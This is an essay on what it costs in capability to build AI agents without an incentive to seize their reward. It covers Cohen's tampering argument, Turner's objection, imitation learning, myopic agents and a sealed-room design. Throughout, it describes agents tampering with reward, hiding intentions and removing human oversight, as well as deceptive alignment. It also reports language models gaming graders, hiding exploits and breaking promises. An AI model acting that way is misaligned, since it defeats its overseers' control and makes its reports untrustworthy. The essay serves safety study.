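# What it costs in capability to build AI agents that have no incentive to take control of their own reward

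## Why a reward-maximizing agent might seize its reward, and how to measure the cost of preventing it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical signal called reward. The agent acts, receives observations and a reward, and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The goal of training is a policy that collects a lot of reward. Researchers have used RL to build programs that beat people at chess and Go and, according to an article on the technology site The Decoder, to create new designs for nuclear fusion reactors. Developers of large language models also use RL. After a model learns to predict text (pretraining), an automated grader scores its answers or code, and the score serves as the reward.

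An agent's horizon is how far ahead it looks. One common way to set the horizon is discounting, where the agent maximizes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with r₁ the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent as much as an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to work for it. At γ = 0.9999, it counts almost in full. An agent that considers only the next reward or the next few is called myopic. Many valuable jobs require a long horizon, because their early steps are useful only because of results that arrive much later.

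Reward provision is the whole physical process that produces the reward signal and delivers it to the agent, including any people involved. For example, a person might press a key, or a camera might film a production line and a program turn the picture into a number. An agent intervenes in reward provision, or tampers with reward, when it acts on this process so that reward is high whether or not the task is done. Some AI safety researchers expect a capable agent with a long horizon to prefer tampering to doing the task. They have proposed designs that would lack this incentive, including agents with short horizons and programs that imitate people. Each design reduces performance somewhat, and whether the loss is worth accepting depends first on whether the danger is real.

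### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyzed an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observations. They concluded that such an agent can never distinguish the signal about its goal from the goal itself. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explains the reasoning at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

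The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, which sets aside the most obvious difficulty, that nobody knows how to measure what we want. The box's owner points a camera at it, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world for the agent, as programmers can for chess, so it has to learn from experience how its actions lead to reward.

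The agent eventually has a long record of rewards, and at least two hypotheses fit it. The world hypothesis (Cohen calls it "distal") is that reward equals the number on the box, and the signal hypothesis ("proximal") is that reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two hypotheses agree on every past reward, and more experience of the same kind cannot show which is right.

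The agent can test the two hypotheses by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera lens. The reward will still match the number on the box if the world hypothesis is right, but will match the number on the paper if the signal hypothesis is right. It has to match the paper, because the agent's program receives the camera's reading, and any interference with that signal changes the reward. The agent therefore discards the world hypothesis.

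The trainers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as void. Cohen answers that a small amendment would make the signal hypothesis fit the data again: reward is what the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. He allows that enough complications of this sort might make the hypothesis so unwieldy that an agent would never adopt it, and he would like someone to study the idea.

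An agent that acts on the signal hypothesis still has to deal with people. Paper over the lens yields a reward of 1 today, but somebody could take the paper down or switch the machine off tomorrow. Over a long horizon, the agent does better if nobody can undo its trick, so the argument ends with the agent removing people's ability to interfere, and hiding its intentions until then. Even after that, it would have no natural point at which to stop making its reward more secure. In Cohen's example, an agent that can cut the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million will do so, even if the remaining threat is a comet. The University of Oxford's summary for the public, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the agent building an ever more secure fortress around its sensors, using energy that people would need for growing food.

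The claim applies only to agents capable enough to carry out such a plan. Cohen does not think merely human-level AI poses this danger, and in the interview he considers it plausible, though not likely, that such agents are another eighty years away.

### Six assumptions, and the designs that deny them

Cohen restates and defends the assumptions behind the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words they are:

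1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty: it weighs what a piece of information is worth against what the information costs, and acts accordingly.
3. It does not start with so strong a leaning toward the world hypothesis that it dismisses the signal hypothesis untested.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is possible and cheap.
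5. If nobody can conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules a feat out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve it. The feat in question is lasting control of reward provision.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player at any winnable game. Here people are the weaker player, and the game is over resources and infrastructure.

Whether a rational agent tests the signal hypothesis depends on its prior belief, the reward it gives up to run the test, and its planning horizon. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability p, control of the signal would add g to its reward at every step for T steps, and running the test means giving up c in reward. The test is worth running if p × g × T > c. With p = 1%, g = 0.2 and c = 1, that requires a horizon longer than 500 steps, so an agent that looks five steps ahead would not run the test.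 With the same g and c, an agent that put p at one in a billion would need a horizon of more than five billion steps.

A chess program is probably in that last position. The theory that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than one that includes the planet Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that stores the result, and Cohen accepts that his third assumption fails in this case. He doubts that useful agents will keep such narrow models of the world, because most work in the economy involves computers, cameras and people. Once an agent models those in detail, the hypothesis that reward comes from the stored signal adds little complexity.

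The safer designs each aim at a weak point in this chain, or avoid it altogether.

| Design | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Imitation learner, trained to reproduce what a person would do | None of the six in particular: it does not plan toward reward, so the argument has nothing to work on |
| Short-horizon agent | That a test is cheap (4): the test eats up much of the time that counts for the agent |
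| Short-horizon agent sealed in with its operator until the task ends | That some way to seize control exists (5) |
| Quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of what a person would do | Rational planning under uncertainty (2) |
| Pessimistic agent, which rates each plan by the worst credible forecast | Rational planning under uncertainty (2) |
| Agent that infers its goal from human behavior | Nothing for certain; perhaps the absence of a strong prior leaning (3) |
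| Agent that stops learning | That a test is possible (4) |

The table omits the option of adding a second AI as a guard because Cohen thinks it fails. A guard capable enough to be useful would also gain from controlling its own reward, and a more advanced agent could offer it that control.

In his essay, Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without precautions against the danger he describes will, by luck, violate at least one of the argument's assumptions. Adding the other routes to survival, including laws that prevent such agents, brings the total to at most 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. All of his estimates are deliberately optimistic, but they are one researcher's judgments and nobody has a way to check them. The structure of the argument is more useful than the total because a critic can say which step fails.

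### Turner's objection

The best-known criticism disputes that the agent is trying to get reward at all, which the first assumption takes for granted. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on RL theory, made this criticism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, if it can have only one, reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task. An agent can be good at collecting reward without meeting this definition.

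His argument is based on how reward changes a neural network during training. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm changes the network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it drops trash in a can. The computations active at that moment are about trash, cans and arms, so training strengthens those and doesn't add a thought about reward. Now suppose the robot later learns that a button delivers its rewards. Training has never reinforced seeking the button, and pressing it would make the robot care less about trash. That is a bad outcome by the standards the robot has acquired, so it leaves the button alone.

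Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it. By the same reasoning, evolution's selection for genetic fitness should have produced people who spend their lives maximizing it, and it did not. Selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favors reaching red objects exactly as much as it favors getting reward. Turner also sets aside the theorems that guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the reward-maximizing policy, because they hold only under conditions that no real system meets, such as trying every action.

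In a later note, Turner limits the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards of past actions, without learning to predict what future actions would bring. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would seize its reward, but considers that irrelevant to systems people will train. He also says he has not analyzed what changes when the system is a pretrained language model. This last gap has turned out to matter a good deal, because a language model has read about RL, graders and cheating before it receives its first reward, whereas Turner's robot had to discover that reward exists.

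Cohen's reply concerns tasks where the goal is not known beforehand. An agent might meet one unfamiliar video game after another and play each fifty times. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to find out what raises the score, and then do it. The agent is therefore treating certain observations as evidence about its goal and choosing actions on that basis, and it can act on the equipment that delivers those observations. Cohen thinks the disagreement is partly about wording, since "the agent believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent just wants to win at chess" describe the same machine. He prefers the first phrasing because it shows that the machine must have a very strong prior in favor of the world hypothesis.

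He told Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow optimizer and is still acting on humans. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance, while an RL algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on situations that have not happened yet. In the essay, he adds that people are a poor guide because many human drives are innate and did not come from reward.

The video-game example shows that an agent cannot do some tasks well without using reward as information, but it doesn't show that a network that has learned to do this in new games will also do it when scheduling hospital shifts. Cohen argues briefly that a network will consider a strategy elsewhere once it has worked in one place, and will find that it works there too. Turner would say that the network's narrower habits already schedule shifts well enough that it would gain nothing from that strategy. They disagree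 about what training produces, which neither can settle by argument.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, provides the most direct evidence so far. A model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to carry out its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. So the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed.

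They did this by further training a model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, written as though some claim were true. One copy of the model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prizes honesty. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Every document set had to set the grader against another authority, because in early trials with only one authority, models inferred that if one party liked something the others probably did too, which made the results useless.

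The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The grader's influence also trended upward through the run across fourteen coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents put users and leadership at odds, with no grader involved, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

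Learning to cheat strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open cheating made models behave worse on unrelated prompts.

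Similar signs have appeared in other developers' models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model on that test setup. Anthropic found internal traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning in those cases mentioned grading.

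These results are hard to reconcile with Turner's picture of a network that learns only about trash and cans. The models represent the grader and act on what they think it will reward, and they did so more as RL went on. But the o3 checkpoint that broke its promise still finished its coding task, so it was not choosing reward over the task, and it did not touch the machinery that delivers reward. The study defines reward-seeking broadly enough to include both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it only to avoid modification, and it allows that a model may show the trait in coding but not in conversation. Its suggestion that such a model might one day try to seize the reward process is a conjecture about the limiting case. So the claim that RL does not teach models to track reward looks wrong for at least some current language models, but this evidence does not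 refute the claim that trained systems will not give up the task for the reward signal.

If that second claim is right, a developer who shortens an agent's horizon or ties it to human behavior to prevent tampering sacrifices performance to guard against something that was not going to happen. The same restrictions might still reduce ordinary cheating on tests, but that is a smaller benefit and would justify a smaller loss of performance. If the claim is wrong and Cohen's other assumptions hold, almost any loss of performance is worth accepting to prevent tampering.

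### What counts as a cost

Capability cost is the performance lost by choosing a safer design, and it takes three forms which need separate measurements.

A design can lower the ceiling, the best result the system can ever reach. Imitation learners raise this worry. An apprentice cook who only reproduces the head chef's dishes may become as good as the chef, but no amount of practice will make her better.

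A design can make an agent less efficient, so that it needs more data or more human time to reach the same standard. A learner driver who hands the wheel to the instructor at every unfamiliar junction may still learn to drive well, but will need many more lessons. Cohen's pessimistic agent works in roughly this way, calling on a human mentor whenever all its options look bad.

Preventing an agent from seizing its reward can also rule out whole kinds of task. A gardener judged only on how the garden looks this evening will mow the lawn but never plant an oak, and a short-horizon agent may likewise neglect work whose benefits come later. An agent sealed in a room with its operator can advise the operator but cannot run anything outside.

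Capability cost has to be measured by how much of the task gets done, and the fair comparison is with an unrestricted agent that is still doing the task. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) observes that RL agents sometimes find better strategies than the task's designer, and then asks what "better" means. Reward is the wrong measure because an agent can collect it without doing the task. An agent with paper over its camera collects 1.0 at every step, while an honest agent that has brought the world to 0.7 collects 0.7. Measured by reward, the honest agent looks 30% worse, although it did all the useful work.

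The capability of the tested systems also matters. Cohen notes in his essay that holding an agent close to human behavior works very well while RL agents are weaker than people, but predicts that it will become far less useful once they are generally stronger. If he is right, a small loss of capability measured in a present-day system may tell us little about the loss in the agents his argument concerns.

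## Learning by imitation

An imitation learner has no incentive to tamper with reward because it does not choose its actions for their results. Its developers collect a record of what people did in many situations, such as the next word a writer typed after each stretch of text, and train a network to predict that record. For each situation x, the network assigns a probability to every possible action. The developers then adjust the network to reduce the loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the action the person took. If the network gave the writer's next word a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.6, and raising the probability to 25% reduces it to about 1.4. To act, the network picks an action at random, using the probabilities it has predicted.

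Nothing that happens after an imitation learner makes a prediction affects its loss, so it has nothing to gain from lasting control of its training signal. When an RL agent sends an email, the reply can change its later rewards, and training makes such emails more or less likely accordingly. For an imitation learner, each training example ends with the prediction, and the correct answer was recorded before training began. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this kind of training amounts to RL with an extremely short horizon, in which the agent is rewarded only for predicting correctly.

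### Would a very good imitator be safe?

A capable imitator might still be dangerous if training happened to produce a network that plans for its own purpose. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this is unlikely to end in human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An advanced imitator is assumed to imitate people well, and a system that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating them very badly in both respects.

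One difficulty is that nobody has a record of how people act when they have the power to dominate everyone else, and some people might use that power. One reply is that an imitator with human skills will not gain that much power. This is more convincing for one imitator working at human speed than for a million fast copies, because no human demonstrator has been in the position of those copies.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper on six objections from other researchers. The two most serious both depend on a planner forming inside the imitator and taking over its behavior.

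Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. A network that predicts a mathematician's next line may have to choose which step to work out first. These choices serve the goal of accurate prediction, and the component that makes them might infer that it could predict better if it had more computers, and therefore if it controlled the people who own them.

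Cohen and Hutter point out that this goal is very short-term, since the prediction is over in moments. Their main reply is that the component has little reason to believe its choices affect the outside world. It could believe that they affect only the computation in progress, or that they also affect the outside world through the physical computer. Both beliefs fit its experience, because engineers build computers so that a running program does not disturb anything else before it produces its output, but the first belief is simpler. This holds even though the network needs a detailed model of Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer. To compare options, the component also has to know what would follow from choices it doesn't make, and linking those choices to the state of one particular machine is an extra assumption that no observation supports.

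In Cohen's argument about RL agents, a detailed model of the world makes it easy to add the hypothesis that reward comes from a stored signal. This reply reaches a different conclusion because an RL agent has seen its actions change the world many times, and the inner planner never has. The reply is therefore fairly strong for a network that learns only from old records. It is weakest in assuming that the network will favor the simplest belief. A network trained on thousands of pages about data centers and machine learning may arrive at the wider belief more easily than the belief's complexity suggests.

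The other objection, deceptive alignment, comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Suppose part of the network has a goal of its own and knows that it is in training. It could imitate people perfectly until training ends, so that the adjustments don't change it, and then pursue its goal. The loss would be the same for this network as for an honest imitator because the two make the same predictions during training.

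Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper draws its examples from RL agents and claims only that deception might happen. They give two reasons to doubt that it would happen in imitators. First, the planner would need to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment and to regard the adjusted network as itself, and accurate prediction requires neither belief. Second, the planner could not protect itself. Some part of the network has to predict people, and during training the planner contributes only its approval of the result, so training would tend to replace it with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter expect this even if the planner shares its parameters with the predictor. Similarly, a network that has learned to recognize both pictures and music will gradually lose its ability to recognize music if its training continues on pictures alone.

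They do not consider this conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The argument also predicts the direction of change but not its speed, so a useless planner could still be there when training ends. But the planner would first have to arise, and the deceptive-alignment argument gives no reason why training on predictions would favor it over an honest imitator. There is a good case that imitating people is safe, though it rests on plausibility rather than experiments.

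### The demonstrator's ceiling

The obvious drawback of imitation is that it can limit how well an agent performs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an imitator reproduces the mixture of several experts' choices exactly, its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. For example, if three doctors choose the right treatment 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, an exact imitator of all three is right 70% of the time.

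An imitator can get more done than its demonstrator, without making better decisions, by working faster and running as many copies. One that works twenty times as fast as its demonstrator finishes a forty-hour week's work in two hours, and a company could run thousands of copies at once. Speed and copying help little with work that has to wait for outside events, such as a clinical trial, or with problems that no demonstrator would solve in any amount of time.

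Pooling experts can improve the decisions too. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position, and 10% choose each of six worse moves. An exact imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. Its developers can lower the sampling temperature τ, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, the imitator plays the best move 73% of the time, and near τ = 0 it almost always does. Lowering the temperature thus works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, which removes mistakes that they do not share.

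Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates by training small networks on the written moves of online chess games, without telling them the rules. Three networks saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of around 1500. The third did not exceed its limit, and the researchers suspect that its data were less varied. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. Most of the benefit came from playing much better in a small number of positions. The researchers say they found only that imitation removed errors, and no evidence that an imitator can devise solutions that a human expert could not. Pooling many people's moves therefore raises the limit on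 an imitator's performance from the level of the best demonstrator to something like the crowd's best judgment. This helps a lot when people make scattered mistakes, but not when they all make the same one.

### Errors over long tasks

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, the agent would need to get each one right 99.93% of the time.

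This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which overstates an imitator's chance of success. A mistake can put the agent in a situation its demonstrators never faced, where it has few examples to follow, and that makes the next mistake more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that one mistake can lead to completely different events. Their imitator limits this danger by asking the demonstrator for help, less and less often as it learns. However, the calculation also treats every error as fatal, which understates the chance of success. An agent that repairs half of its mistakes has a fatal error rate of 0.5% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 61%.

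RL seems to help mainly with these repairs. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents before and after RL on tasks with many steps. Placed in the same situation as the original, the RL-trained version of a small model chose the better next action only 47% of the time in a coding task and 43% in a grid puzzle, so it was slightly worse on single steps. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the RL-trained version did better 67% and 66% of the time. Continuing from such errors, it completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, against 22.9% for the original. Its advantage shrank when the agent could take only a few steps, and disappeared or reversed on some tasks.

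Zhu and colleagues also found that the original model would have been fairly likely to take most of the RL-trained agent's individual actions, but was far less likely to produce a whole successful sequence of them. The probabilities multiply here too, so an agent that takes each of fifty necessary steps four times out of five will complete all fifty about once in 70,000 attempts. An imitator may therefore be capable of every step of a long task and still almost never finish it. Demonstrations of people recovering from mistakes might provide some of the missing capability.

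### What reinforcement learning adds

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to RL on problems with checkable answers. To make its R1-Zero model, DeepSeek applied this training directly to a base model, which has learned only by predicting text. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches them something new or makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

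Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Over one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26% to 42%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

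Lucky guesses could produce this pattern in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that a base model solved on an easy benchmark, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The code results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports a smaller check in which a base model, given 64 attempts, solved all 29 problems that RL had apparently taught it to solve.

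When a program can check the answers, a developer can run an imitator a hundred times and keep an attempt that passes, so the loss is mostly one of efficiency. Without such a check, someone has to pick out the one good business plan among a hundred, and an agent assisting a surgeon cannot undo 99 failed operations. The single-attempt score is the relevant measure for these tasks.

In ProRL, the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, researchers ran RL for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and reported that the model learned to solve problems its predecessor could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts per question. On a hard graph-coloring task, RL had raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but the original and RL-trained models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. ProRL still led on a few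 other puzzles at the largest number of attempts tried. Long RL can evidently reach some new solutions, but in this case it lost more than it gained. Across all the benchmarks, ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the original model never did, and failed 175 that the original had solved.

What imitation lacks may be quite small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that RL had improved from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition problems. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL-trained model's first choice of token (a word or part of a word) wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. Making the base model's likeliest solutions even likelier, without using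 the RL-trained model, brought no gain on these problems, although a similar method, low temperature, worked in chess. So the right decisions are few, but on hard problems they are not simply the ones to which the imitator gives the highest probability.

RL's advantage may be larger when an agent has to gather information as it goes. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a search tool and trained one copy by RL and another by imitation of expert searches, using the same 200 problems. For each type of question, they counted how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

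| Type of question | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

In the last row, imitation hurt performance and RL improved it. The improvement from 77 to 81 could easily be chance, since RL gained five questions and lost one. There is stronger evidence that RL did better than imitation, because the RL-trained copy solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy missed, and the reverse happened only once. However, the researchers built the expert searches from notes on which paragraphs contained the answer, not from records of skilled people searching, so better demonstrations might have improved the results of imitation.

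Whether RL can teach a behavior also depends on how often the imitator already does it by chance. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny language models on simulated puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The RL algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so it can reinforce switching only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. Runs expected to include about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. When the training games showed the switch in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs did.

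If this carries over to large models, the disagreement over whether RL teaches new skills or only brings out existing ones may reflect different training budgets as much as different theories. A skill that the imitator shows once in a million attempts is present in principle, but only a developer with a very large training budget will ever see it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a compatible view that RL sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its ability. The experiments described here used far smaller models than the leading commercial ones, and much less RL, so they probably understate what a well-funded developer would give up by relying on imitation alone, particularly for long tasks.

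Few developers make that choice. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading language models are RL agents trained to stay close to a purely predictive model, so imitation is the starting point for further optimization.

### Imitating a model trained by reinforcement learning

A developer can get much of RL's benefit without using RL on a new model by training it to imitate the output of a model that has already had RL, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model trained with RL. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which RL on the same base model had not achieved. Similarly, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity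 in LLMs* (2026), RL raised scores at both 1 and 256 attempts after a teacher had given guidance on problems at or beyond the model's limit.

Wu and colleagues compared RL with imitation of worked solutions, using the same base model and the same set of mathematics problems. On one benchmark, RL scored 41% with a single attempt and imitation scored 36%, but with 256 attempts imitation scored 67% and RL 55%. Distillation also complicates the ProRL result, because the starting model that caught up with the ProRL-trained model had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1 rather than by imitating people.

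Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, however, is about imitating people. It relies on the fact that no human has ever taken control of humanity, which is not evidence about a teacher that learned to maximize reward over a long horizon. Distillation does not reward the student for the consequences of its actions, so it gives the student no new incentive to take control of anything. But a perfect imitator does whatever its teacher would do, so if the teacher would take over its reward process when it got the chance, the student would take the same actions even without an incentive of its own.

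The records presumably affect how much of this the student picks up. Worked solutions to mathematics problems contain little about how the teacher would treat the people who control its reward, and developers can discard suspicious examples before training. Records of long tasks on real computers would teach more valuable skills, but would also include more of the teacher's habits around tests and graders. Filtering would not help against a teacher that hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them.

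The distillation results above measure how many problems a model solves, so they can't show whether the incentive comes back. Researchers could test a milder version of the question by training a fresh model to imitate the late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, then repeating the experiment that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3. If the new model's behavior followed the grader's supposed preferences as closely as o3's did, distillation would have copied that tendency along with o3's skill.

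## Agents that care only about the near future

An imitation learner doesn't search for actions that work better than a person's. A developer who wants that search can train an agent on reward but make it myopic, so that taking control of its reward would take too long to be worthwhile. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the agent might, for instance, count only its next five rewards or discount later ones severely.

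Caring only about the near future makes an agent less capable in some ways, but it doesn't limit how much past data the agent can learn from. A taxi driver who cares only about the current fare still knows the city from thousands of earlier trips. Similarly, a developer can divide an agent's work into episodes, which are stretches of activity with a definite end. The agent can learn about the world from every past episode while choosing its actions only for the reward in the present one.

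### When seizing reward pays

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step. Seizing the reward channel takes c steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and afterwards pays the maximum of 1.0 per step. The agent knows this, and nobody will stop it. If it counts the next T rewards equally, honest work earns 0.8T and seizing the channel earns T − c. Seizing is better when

T − c > 0.8T, which simplifies to T > 5c.

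With c = 100, an agent that looks 400 steps ahead expects a total reward of 320 from honest work and 300 from seizing the reward channel, so it works honestly. An agent that looks 600 steps ahead expects 480 from honest work and 500 from seizing the channel, so it seizes the channel.

Discounting gives a similar threshold. Honest work is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) to the agent and seizing is worth γᶜ/(1 − γ), so the agent does better by seizing when γᶜ > 0.8. For c = 100, this requires γ above about 0.9978. At γ = 0.99, seizing is worth less than half as much as honest work.

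The threshold also depends on how much reward the agent earns from honest work, so a horizon that is safe for easy tasks may be too long for hard ones. If honest work earns a per step, seizing control yields more reward when T > c/(1 − a). For an agent that earns 0.99 per step, the horizon must exceed 100c, but for one that is stuck on a hard task and earns 0.1, it need only exceed about 1.1c.

Suppose the same agent could spend 100 steps building a tool, such as a program that catches its mistakes. It would earn nothing while building and 1.0 per step afterwards, all of it honestly. The inequality is the same as before, because the agent compares only the amounts and timing of rewards, and these are identical for the two plans. With a 400-step horizon, it therefore refuses to build the tool, just as it refuses to seize the channel. Since 1.0 is the highest reward available, no honest project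 can earn more reward than a seizure that takes equally long. Any horizon long enough for the agent to build the tool is also long enough to make an equally quick seizure worthwhile.

A short horizon is thus most useful where seizing control would take much longer than the honest investments that matter. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent optimizing its rewards over the next hour would try to take over the world, though he is nervous about extending the limit. At the rewards in the example, an agent with a one-hour horizon would spend at most 12 minutes on the tool, but up to 48 minutes on one that raised its reward from 0.2 to 1.0. The agent loses most by passing up slow investments with modest but lasting benefits, such as maintaining equipment or training staff.

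Caring only about the near future limits which jobs an agent can do. An agent that gets its reward only when a job is finished needs a horizon as long as the job, so the limit matters more as developers assign longer jobs. Developers can still get the agent to do some of the work it would otherwise not do if a person who looks further ahead rewards it for building a tool that will be useful later.

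### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that gains nothing from power over the outside world, no matter how quickly it could get that power. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

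The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. The operator sits inside the box with the agent, which can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, the agent has already received all of the episode's reward. In older proposals for boxing an AI, the operator sits outside the box, where a clever agent could persuade the operator to act on its behalf during the episode.

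Cohen and colleagues sketch the room as a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, separated by near-vacuums. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy the whole installation if a pressure sensor detects a leak. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford it. The agent could then have a longer horizon than would be safe without the room. For example, it might spend a day developing a mathematical method and use it the next day, as long as the operator could stay in the room.

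To learn, BoMAI sometimes hands over a whole episode to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses the agent's actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. The main theorem about its ability compares V(agent), the reward it can expect in an episode, with V(mentor), the reward the mentor could expect in its place. As the number of episodes grows without limit,

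lim inf [V(agent) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0.

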